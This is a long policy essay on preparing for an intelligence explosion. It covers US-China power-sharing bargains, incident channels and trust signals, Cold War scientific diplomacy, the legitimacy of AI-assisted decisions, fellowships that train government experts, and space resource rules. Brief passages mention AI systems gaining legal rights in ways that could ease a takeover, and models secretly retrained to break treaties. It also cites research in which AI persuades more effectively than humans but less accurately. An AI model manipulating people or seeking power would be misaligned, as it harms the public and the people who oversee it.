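MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China agree to share power and resources regardless of which reaches superintelligence first. Such a deal can appeal to both because each further gain matters less than the one before. The first fifth of the resources might make everyone in a country safe and rich, while the last fifth would mostly add to what they already had.

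A simple formula with this property values a share *x* of all resources at √*x*. A country with a 20% chance of winning then compares:

- a guaranteed 20%: √0.2 = 0.45
- a 20% chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.20

The guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. The country should accept any guaranteed share above 4%, because √0.04 is 0.20, the value of the gamble. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, should accept anything above 64%. That leaves 32% of all resources for the two to bargain over.

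If one side's chance of winning is *p*, the amount left to bargain over is:

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The opportunity to negotiate shrinks as the race becomes easier to predict, well before anybody wins. If two sides are equally likely to win, half of everything is open to negotiation, but once one side's chance has fallen to 1%, only about 2% is.

A deal could also make the race safer by lowering enmity between teams. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity leads teams to cut corners. Enmity is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and it falls to 0.5 if the winner keeps 80% and gives the loser 20%. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the narrower spread of capabilities in the model, this drop in enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

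These results depend on what leaders want and believe. A ruler who mainly wants to dominate others may value the last fifth more than the first, and would then prefer the gamble. Overconfidence is another obstacle. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64%, and no split can satisfy both. Under this formula, two equally confident rivals can make a deal only if each puts its chance of winning at about 71% or less. A deal would be difficult to reach if American officials are as confident as Mazarr reports.

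A deal between two countries also leaves out everyone else. Other governments would have little reason to see an 80–20 division of the Solar System as legitimate, even if both signatories were happy with it.

### Why the winner would want to break the deal

Once a country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it, while keeping 80% is worth 0.89. It no longer faces the uncertainty that made sharing attractive, and the loser may have nothing left to threaten or offer.

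Ukraine's experience shows the danger of giving up leverage in return for a promise. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise 20 years later by seizing Crimea.

By the formula above, the winner would keep its word if breaking it carried more than about an 11% chance of losing everything. It might be easy to threaten an ordinary country with that risk but impossible to threaten one with superintelligence, so whatever makes the deal binding has to be in place before any country has superintelligence.

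The leader could start sharing with its rival in stages while the race is still going on, by letting the rival own part of its AI companies or by keeping some of the most advanced chips on the rival's territory. Each side would then see whether the other kept small promises before it had to rely on a large one. But this would give away some of the leader's advantage, and its generals would object to that.

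Countries could also build a promise into their AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that countries could make treaties more easily if they could verify that a rival's models follow a published specification. A model that refused to help its own government break the agreement would be a strong safeguard. But the rival would need to know that nobody had secretly retrained the model, and inspectors can't yet reliably check this. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and hope that AI will help.

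A country can also make its promises harder to break by spreading the power to break them among many people. For example, a president might need the legislature, the courts and several companies to go along with a betrayal. This is one reason safeguards against a coup at home could make a country more trustworthy abroad.

### What scientists' private talks achieved in the Cold War

Rivals who distrust each other can start with unofficial diplomacy, in which influential people with no authority to sign agreements discuss a problem in private. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to talk about nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences have continued since.

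The clearest results were technical. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests, so that fewer foreign inspectors would have to visit. The Soviet government took up the idea in its negotiations with the United States. The two sides still couldn't agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

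Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces arms control to a small group of American strategists and scientists who worked out its theory around 1960. One of their less obvious ideas was that missile defences could be dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's. The Kennedy administration adopted much of their thinking, and they spread it to Soviet experts through meetings such as Pugwash. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument about defences when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

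Historians can explain that change without crediting the scientists. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones. Soviet participants also needed their government's permission to attend, so some of what sounded like open discussion may have been official policy. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. Adler does not say that ideas were enough, since politicians had to choose them. The talks probably gave both governments a shared vocabulary and some workable technical options, which they used when their interests allowed.

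Informal contact can also do harm. In late 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year because private conversations with Americans had led him to believe this would be enough. The United States asked for at least eight. Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the two governments, that he had been made to look foolish in front of his colleagues. People in unofficial talks should therefore say clearly and write down what their government has not agreed to.

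The contacts were slow to produce results. The test-ban treaty came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, and the limits on missile defence came after 15. Anyone who wants similar relationships in place for an intelligence explosion in the early 2030s is already starting late.

### American and Chinese talks about AI

Scientists from China and the West have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including in Shanghai in July 2025, and have issued joint warnings about losing control of AI. Official contact has been less steady. The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and had not held a second when President Biden left office.

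President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, revived the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The delegations discussed how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that same week that it was of the utmost importance for the United States to keep its lead. In September he proposed an incident alert system but kept chip export restrictions out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That made it easier to begin, but it set aside one of the subjects that most divide the two countries.

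Later that month they agreed to create a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In their announcements, the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The EconoTimes article cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

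Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They held hands and briefly hugged, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from studying each target to approving a hundred an hour.

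Former US officials defend US-China AI talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument is useful for persuading American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say as little as possible.

### Telling trust from contact

By late 2026 the two governments had a good deal of contact on AI but little evidence of trust. Meetings are a poor measure of trust, because a government that means to cheat will attend them too. An action is informative if a trustworthy government is much more likely to take it than an untrustworthy one. Suppose a trustworthy government would report 50% of the serious accidents that its rival had not noticed, and an untrustworthy one would report 5%. One such report should multiply the odds that the government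 is trustworthy by ten.

In 1986, the Soviet Union let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near its main nuclear test site. Soviet leaders had long resisted foreign monitoring on their territory, so the permission was better evidence that they were serious about a test ban than another speech in favour of one.

Another good test is whether contact continues during a dispute, because an incident channel for AI is of little use if the other side stops answering in a crisis. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The following February, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take the American defence secretary's call.

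A team or funder could look for this order of progress in the new channel:

1. Each government names the officials responsible, and they answer unannounced test messages at night and on holidays.
2. They agree on written examples of what they would and would not report.
3. One side reports something embarrassing that the other could not have discovered, and the other does not exploit it.
4. The channel keeps working through a dispute about something else, such as a new round of chip restrictions.

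The first chance to observe the last of these may come soon, since CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips as one threat to the improved relationship.

Relationships also lapse when people change jobs. If a quarter of the officials on each side leave every year, fewer than one in five pairs of counterparts will both still be there after three years. Kennedy and Khrushchev had learned to deal with each other by the time of the 1963 test ban. Within 15 months, Kennedy had been assassinated and Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power. The direct communications link the two leaders had set up in the summer of 1963 outlasted them both because it belonged to their offices. Diplomats can protect a relationship in the same way by bringing deputies to meetings, keeping shared records and introducing their successors before they leave. Scientists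 help too, because they often stay in a field for decades. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the first Pugwash conference, remained active in the movement until shortly before he died in 2005.

### Whether people accept decisions made by AI

Governments also need their own citizens' acceptance, and experiments suggest that people care who makes decisions. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. They tended to see decision-making by AI alone as illegitimate. When AI worked with politicians, they rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided alone, but thought citizens had less of a say.

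Bigman and Gray (2018) reached a similar result in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, which covers nine studies on subjects such as medicine, law and war. People disliked letting machines make moral decisions even when the results were good, but minded less when the machine only advised. This supports limiting AI to an advisory role, but it could also encourage ministers to sign whatever the system recommends, only so that the public sees a human decision.

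The resistance may weaken as AI improves. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but that the gap shrank when the AI gave them a hearing and explained its decision. People seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they doubted that an AI judge would be accurate and thorough. All three papers asked about imagined decisions, and they predate today's systems. People who trust an AI system with medical questions every day might answer differently, and people whose country is about to lose a claim to the Moon might be less tolerant of an AI's decision than survey volunteers were.

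### How much a fair procedure helps

A fair procedure can make people happier with the same result. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing development projects. Randomly chosen villages voted on the projects directly, while the rest chose them at meetings attended mainly by local leaders. The projects were broadly similar, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute.

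People may also be more likely to follow a rule they chose. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had students play a game in which each player could earn more by not cooperating. Groups voted on whether to penalise this, and a computer then randomly followed or overrode the vote. Students cooperated more under a penalty their group had chosen than under the same penalty imposed by the computer. The comparison accounted for how each student had voted, so the difference did not arise just because cooperative groups chose the penalty.

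But *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports many experiments in which people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on how the authorities had decided. Village projects also have much lower stakes than control of a government or a planet. A fair process might persuade the losers of an ordinary vote to wait for the next one, but it is unlikely to reconcile a country to permanent subordination. The terms of a deal therefore have to be tolerable as well.

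### Winning agreement and earning legitimacy

A government with a capable AI system could try to skip this work and use the AI to persuade people to accept its plan. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with skilled people who had strong incentives to win. AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Training the humans did not appear to close the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*).

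Agreement won this way may be neither informed nor lasting. An earlier paper by Hackenburg and other colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Opponents of the plan can also use the same tools. If one AI system persuades 70% of voters to support a treaty and another can reduce that to 40% the following month, the first result is weak evidence of what voters would accept for thirty years.

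AI can also help people deliberate without pushing them towards a particular answer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, built a system that mediates within small groups in Britain. Each member writes an opinion, and the AI drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. Members then rank and criticise the drafts, and the AI revises the top-ranked one. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms.

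This is a promising result, and a mediator that can work with thousands of groups at once would be very useful during an intelligence explosion. But the participants only had to agree on a few paragraphs, and none of them had to pay a tax or give up a weapon because of what the group wrote. The organisers also chose the questions, which is often the most important power in politics.

Many people may not want to take part in discussions run by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join such discussions than ones run by humans, and less confident in their quality. If the people who distrust AI stay away, a government could get broad agreement among everyone else and still face a revolt.

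An official who wants legitimacy can check whether the people affected could have changed the result. Before a consultation on digital minds, for example, the government could publish which parts of its bill are open to change and give the bill's opponents the same AI tools as its supporters. Afterwards it could publish what it changed and why. If nothing changed, or if support collapses once people hear the best case against the bill, the consultation has produced agreement without much legitimacy.

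### What AI could speed up

One objection to starting now is that AI will make all of this faster. It could translate instantly, search millions of possible deals, and let every citizen ask questions about a treaty in plain language. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that exchange their governments' secrets, agree on a deal, and forget everything except its terms. AI inspectors would also reduce the need for trust.

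This is a strong objection to spending years on the details of a bargain, but a weaker one to working on the relationship, because both sides would have to trust the AI system that negotiates or inspects. Chinese officials have good reason to suspect an American-built inspector of spying, and American officials would suspect a Chinese one. The two governments could settle this by building the inspector together, attacking it for a year or two to find its weaknesses, and starting with sites that neither side minds revealing. Future AI advisors could probably design a better inspector, but they could not give the two governments a history of testing one and finding that it worked.

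Some human steps could take less time under pressure. After the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, the Soviet Union and the United States took less than a year to agree on their first communications link. A serious AI accident might similarly lead governments to agree in months on what ordinary diplomacy would not achieve in a decade. Even then, officials would act faster if they already knew whom to call. The most sensible work now is therefore cheap and specific: building relationships between a few scientists and officials on each side, testing an incident channel, and making one small agreement early enough that both sides have had a chance to break it.

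## Training and placing people

A paper on how to prevent a coup helps a government only if somebody there has read it, remembers it when a warning arrives and can tell whether it still applies. So people preparing for an intelligence explosion can also train experts and help them get jobs where leaders will ask for their advice.

### Why people can outlast papers

Leaders will have very little time to learn during an intelligence explosion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagines waking up every day to ten enormous developments and having time to focus on only two. He expects this shortage of attention to cause bad decisions even when nobody is trying to seize power. Leaders will fall back on what they and their staff already know. Because political terms and senior appointments usually last years, many of them will have taken their jobs before the explosion began.

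Governments can't hire experts quickly once they need them, and the usual wait would be very long during an intelligence explosion. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) reports that the US federal government takes an average of 98 days to hire somebody, more than twice as long as private employers.

Expertise also makes AI advice more useful. Someone who has studied space law might notice that an AI-written treaty relies on inspections that no government has ever accepted, and ask for a version without them. A newcomer may not notice the problem. Experts can also revise their views and take them from one job to the next, as American officers trained at the Naval War College did.

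MacAskill and Moorhouse want a few experts even on problems that can mostly wait, such as nanotechnology. In the interview, MacAskill asks for at least one person with deep expertise on each of a long list of neglected subjects, and wants that person to be known as the expert on it. Officials in a hurry will call someone they have heard of. Such an expert could also notice that a deferred problem is arriving early. But relying on one expert per subject is risky. If each expert has a 30% chance of having moved on by the time the problem arrives, adding a second cuts the chance of having nobody to 9%, as long as they don't leave for the same reason.

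### What the programmes report

The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for one or two years. It pays them $78,000 to $190,000 or more a year. Its job advert *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026. The advert also gives a placement rate of 100%, which is less impressive than it sounds because host offices don't pay the fellows' salaries. Horizon reports that a large majority of its alumni stay in policy and public service. Founders Pledge's earlier review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put that share at 100%, but fewer people had finished the fellowship by then.

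TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2015. By December 2025 it had placed 130, of whom 35 (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). TechCongress also reports that two-thirds of its alumni work in the public sector or for social impact, so its success rate depends heavily on which jobs count as successes.

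GovAI, a research organisation based in London, runs three-month fellowships in AI governance. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 18,000 applications and 81 fellows, or fewer than one fellow for every 200 applications. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are studying, hold temporary roles or work in other fields.

The post *Where do AI safety fellows go* examines 647 profiles of people who took part in nine fellowships, including GovAI's, and estimates that about 80% still work in AI safety. The author judged quickly, partly with AI tools, whether each person was still in the field. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all participants. People who left the field have less reason to mention it, so the true share is probably lower. More than a fifth of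 the sample had done more than one fellowship, so a funder who adds up the programmes' totals will count some people more than once.

Even a permanent job may not last until the expert is needed. Two of the five TechCongress fellows who became congressional staff in 2025 joined Senator Cynthia Lummis and Representative Jan Schakowsky. Neither legislator sought re-election in 2026, so anyone still on their staff will need a new job in January 2027. Committee staff often lose their jobs when the other party takes control of a chamber. Jobs at federal agencies are no safer. Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* (2026) describes the mass layoffs there in 2025. Programmes can reduce this risk by placing people with both parties and in several branches of government.

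### What participants would have done otherwise

These retention figures don't measure how many people would have found similar jobs without a fellowship. Programmes choose applicants who are already able and keen, and many would have entered the field anyway. Founders Pledge relies on fellows' statements that the programme affected their decision to enter public service. *Alumni outcomes*, from ERA, another fellowship programme, includes testimonials, one of them from a fellow who credits the programme with a big counterfactual impact. These statements are some evidence, but people are bad at judging what they would otherwise have done, and gratitude may lead them to overstate a programme's effect.

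Linos and colleagues provide a much better comparison. They compared how employment changed after the application for 2,141 fellows and finalists from four US public service fellowships. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but did not take part. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and a smaller gap persisted for at least eight years after the programme began. But 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point.

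This is good evidence that fellowships can change careers, but the selectors may have rejected some finalists for weaknesses that also hurt their later careers. None of the four programmes specialises in AI. AI experts can earn far more in industry, so a fellowship could matter more in drawing them into government, or they could leave sooner.

AI fellowships could run a stronger test cheaply. With 18,000 applications, GovAI surely has more good finalists than places. It could fill the last ten places in each cohort by lottery among finalists it rates about equally, then compare the jobs held by those who were selected and those who weren't after one, three and five years. The groups would be small at first, but several programmes could combine their results.

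### Whether expert staff change decisions

TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits its fellows with helping to organise a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and driving the passage of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. These examples show that fellows get important work, but not how much difference the fellows made. Congress passed the Xinjiang law almost unanimously, so it would probably have passed without any particular aide, though a good aide may have improved the text.

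California's SB 53 is a clearer recent case of experts changing a decision, since its sponsor amended the bill to follow a report by the governor's experts. But those experts included people like Fei-Fei Li, whose reputation took decades to build. A European case is closer to the training programmes. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The code details how companies can meet their legal obligations. The role gave him more direct influence on the rules than most researchers get, though we can't tell from his title which clauses he changed.

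Funders could learn more by studying offices instead of fellows. A fellowship programme may not have enough technologists for every congressional office that wants one. If the programme chose among those offices at random, an independent reviewer could later compare their amendments and hearing questions without knowing which offices had a fellow.

### What a useful expert might cost

Suppose a funder wants someone in government who understands how AI could help a president seize power. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, and each cost includes the money spent on people who dropped out at earlier steps.

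| Step | Assumption | Cost per person who reaches this step |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit, train and pay a fellow for 18 months | $250,000 each | $250,000 |
| The fellow gets a placement | 95% | $263,000 |
| The fellow is in a relevant post five years later | 40% | $658,000 |
| The fellow would not have been in such a post anyway | 50% | $1.3 million |
| A decision-maker consults the fellow in time | 20% | $6.6 million |

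The first figure is roughly Horizon's salaries plus the cost of selection and training. Research fellowships can be much cheaper. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, including all its research, or $147,000 per fellow, so each fellowship must have cost much less than that. The 40% lies between TechCongress's 27% and GovAI's 60%, though neither measures quite the same thing. The last two percentages are guesses.

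Raising the chance of consultation from 20% to 60% would cut the total from $6.6 million to $2.2 million. Raising the placement rate, which programmes like to advertise, from 95% to 100% would save only about $330,000. A funder should therefore ask which post a fellow will hold and who will call them in an emergency. A less prestigious placement with the committee that oversees the armed forces may be better than one in a famous office where the fellow answers letters.

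The same $6.6 million would pay for 40 years of one person's work on policy proposals, at $165,000 a year. Under the earlier assumptions about proposals, that work would lead to one adopted proposal on average. One consulted expert may be worth as much as one adopted safeguard, because an expert may advise on several decisions. A proposal is also more likely to succeed if somebody inside government understands it, so the two kinds of work are probably worth more together than either is alone.

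### Reasons for doubt

#### AI may know more than any trainee

AI systems will probably soon know more about space law than any graduate of a two-year programme. MacAskill hopes politicians will get AI-written briefings each morning, tailored to what they already understand. These would replace much of what policy staff do now. People whose main skill is finding and summarising facts will lose that work early.

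A programme can respond by training people for the parts of the job that AI will take over later than the rest, such as noticing that a system has answered the wrong question or persuading a minister to read an unwelcome report. MacAskill also expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies, so human advisers may remain important in government for longer. Much of the training will lose its value if ministers eventually trust AI advisers whose judgement is better than that of human advisers, so the case for it rests mostly on the period before then.

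#### Training may pass on outdated ideas

GovAI reports that in one of its forecasting projects, AI models had already crossed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. A fellow who had learned those experts' timelines would have confidently given bad advice. Such mistakes can also spread easily from one programme to another, because fellows move between them. *Where do AI safety fellows go* found 13 people who had moved directly between the GovAI and ERA fellowships.

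Programmes can reduce this danger by teaching people to test claims, inviting teachers who reject the usual assumptions, and bringing alumni back for a few days each year to update what they learned. If alumni never disagree with the people who trained them, the programme may be causing premature entrenchment.

#### Graduates may join the companies they were meant to oversee

GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the influential places where its graduates work, so its 60% figure includes people who work for AI developers as well as people who might regulate them. One rough estimate is that about 30 of the 647 alumni, or 4.5%, work at leading AI companies in roles outside the safety teams.

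Some of these moves are useful, since a graduate who helps write a model specification may have more effect than one who comments on it from a ministry. But a graduate who joins a company doesn't provide the government expertise a funder paid for, so funders should ask programmes to report government and company placements separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that agencies raise salaries for experts in AI policy and stop rejecting skilled applicants for lack of formal qualifications. Agencies can't match what AI companies pay, but these changes would help them keep people who already prefer public service.

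#### Two years may be too long

Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed in August 2026, and placements last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). Some of those fellows could still be in their first policy job in 2029. But Horizon's part-time policy training takes only ten weeks, so fellows can start giving advice long before their placements end.

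Teaching people who already hold the right jobs is faster than training and placing new people, which matters if the explosion may come soon. Georgetown University's Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship teaches current congressional staff how technology affects whether laws work. GovAI runs a 12-week, part-time course on AI policy, which 16 people completed in 2025. It planned a round for congressional and executive branch staff in autumn 2026.

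Suppose such a course costs $10,000 per person. If half of the participants are still in their jobs when their knowledge is needed, half of those would not otherwise have learned the material, and leaders consult 20% of that remaining group, the cost is $200,000 per consulted participant. If each is a tenth as useful as a fully trained expert, the same benefit costs $2 million, less than a third of the fellowship's cost. Short courses therefore look like the better first purchase, although they need teachers who already know the material.

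### Generalists and specialists

Congressional offices mostly need generalists. One fellow who became a congressional aide in 2025 covers labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technology for a single representative. TechCongress lists the subjects that all five new aides cover, and neither digital minds nor space is among them. A specialist in either would have little to do in such an office most weeks and would probably fit better at a university or think tank.

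Generalists can also switch problems when events take an unexpected turn. If ten specialists each study a different problem and only two of those problems become urgent, eight will have little to contribute. Ten generalists could all help but might miss a loophole in a clause about asteroids. It therefore makes sense to place generalists inside government and give them a short list of specialists to call. Both groups also need people who can run programmes, organise meetings and explain ideas to the public. GovAI planned to add a track for such people to its 2026 summer fellowship because demand for them was growing.

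Specialists can be existing experts who learn about AI. MacAskill points out that there are few experts in space law and policy, and he would feel much better if they took the intelligence explosion seriously. An experienced space lawyer could probably learn enough about AI in a few months, while an AI researcher might need many years to learn space law and earn diplomats' respect.

A specialist's field also affects how their influence grows. MacAskill expects people who raise the issue of digital beings' rights now to look prophetic if AI advances quickly, and so to have the most influence when it matters most. Space governance may attract little attention for years and then suddenly become urgent, so its specialists need a funder willing to wait or another job in the meantime.

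MacAskill worries that the best-known voice on digital minds could be a single-issue campaigner who ignores how giving AI systems legal rights might make it easier for them to take over. Specialists should therefore learn the basics of related problems, and a funder who can afford two experts on digital minds should consider choosing two who disagree.

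## Three problems taken through the steps

Suppose a funder can pay for 20 researcher-years of early work and is considering three problems: rules for resources in space, legal protection for digital minds, and advanced nanotechnology. The timing formula, progress = ln(1 + *L* + *qAt*), roughly estimates how much the work would add to each. *L* is 20 throughout. *A*, the AI work on the problem each month once good advice is available, is 1,000 researcher-years, a tenth of the earlier figure, because most AI labour will probably go to more profitable subjects. The other entries are guesses.

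| Guess | Space resources | Digital minds | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision comes before good AI advice | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Quality of AI work relative to human work (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Months from advice to decision, if advice comes first (*t*) | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Expected gain from 20 researcher-years | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The gain measures progress towards an answer without accounting for how important the answer is. A funder who considers digital minds three times as important as space should therefore put digital minds first, despite their lower score.

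### Rules for resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But it created no court or police force, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out.

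The treaty doesn't make clear who owns what a company digs up. According to The Space Review, the majority view is that companies can't own the Moon any more than countries can, but lawyers disagree about the ice and metal in it. *Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law, argues that companies may extract resources as long as no country appropriates territory. *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, calls the legality of space mining highly controversial. Several countries, starting with the United States in 2015, have passed laws that allow it anyway. Seventy countries have also signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which are not binding.

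#### What happened to the 2027 forecast

In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027. They cite the *UNISPACE IV Non Paper*, in which the UN's space office, UNOOSA, proposed a large conference for that year and called 2027 pivotal because separate work on space resources, lunar activities and sustainability would come together then.

That timetable now looks optimistic. The UN's space committee has 110 member countries and decides by consensus. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes how the committee's June 2026 session failed to agree on holding the conference, adopting the committee's report or setting an agenda for 2027. Countries also argued over the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected, and the UN's shortage of cash shortened the session by a day.

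A working group under the same committee has made more progress on principles for space resources. Its chair, Steven Freeland, said in April that it was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group published a consolidated draft in September and planned six meetings before April 2027. The principles will not be binding, but Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks they may become the foundations of international law on the subject. So a set of principles by the end of 2027 is quite possible, but a new treaty by then looks very unlikely.

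#### What a first mover could gain

How much the rules matter depends on whether the first country to build industry in space could keep others out. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) put the chance of a large but recoverable lead at about 85%. They give about 5% to a decisive advantage, which would let the leader dominate everyone else without effective opposition. In the remaining 10%, they expect power in space to mostly reflect the existing balance on Earth.

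By their estimates, taking the best orbits and lunar sites would add only $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5–7% of a trillion-dollar programme. A decisive advantage would probably require force, using satellites to destroy rivals' rockets as they launch. Such a system might cost $150–390 billion to set up. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the satellites or threatening war on Earth.

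These probabilities are the judgement of three researchers, but they suggest that drafters should look beyond ownership. The working group is discussing who may keep what they mine, while the worst outcome in the estimates comes from losing all access to space. The 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors. Altaf's *Project Meridian could reshape lunar bases before cislunar weapons arrive* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the US Space Force had signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for interceptors in orbit. The interceptors are for missile defence, and the first demonstration is due in 2028. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock rivals out but hold back from using it. A promise not to interfere with peaceful launches could therefore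 matter more than a perfect definition of ownership.

#### What the formula gives

The result depends almost entirely on the 40% chance that negotiators settle the main rule before good AI advice arrives. The 20 researcher-years add 3.0 if they do and less than 0.01 if they don't.

A critic could object that non-binding principles settle nothing and use a 5% chance of a binding rule instead, which lowers the gain to 0.16. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives a reason to lower it further, guessing that fast growth on Earth would give one country a decisive advantage before it went to space. Few space lawyers have considered what happens if industry in space grows at the speed of an intelligence explosion, so the amount of existing work on that question is close to zero. If a critic instead counted all the work space lawyers have done, and it came to 200 useful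 researcher-years, another 20 would add only about 0.04.

#### Feedback, entrenchment and racing

Feedback is unusually good because new drafts appear every few months. UNOOSA's *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles WG SRA* (2025) put the provisions that lacked a common understanding in a separate part. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes one disputed provision, which would declare that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. A team could predict which of these provisions will survive until April 2027 and have an outsider score the predictions. This would test how well the team understands the negotiators, but not whether the negotiators' text suits an intelligence explosion.

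The consensus rule that makes the principles hard to adopt will also make them hard to amend. A review clause is therefore essential, because the negotiators may not know enough to cover everything. The seabed negotiators, for example, covered only minerals because nobody yet knew about the organisms living on the deep seabed, as Charlotte Verdon points out in *Resource extraction in outer space*. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that restrictions begin when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, but that point may already be close. Stone and colleagues estimate that the space economy is at about 0.6%, mainly because of services such as communications and navigation. Growth in satellite services could trigger the restrictions before anyone had mined anything, so the clause should count only materials extracted beyond Earth.

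A general warning about space is unlikely to start a race, because military planners are already interested. In September the US secretary of war set a 120-day deadline for Project Meridian, a study of future battlefields as far out as the Moon. Publishing estimates of what it would cost to shoot down rivals' rockets is riskier, because Stone and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to price such a plan.

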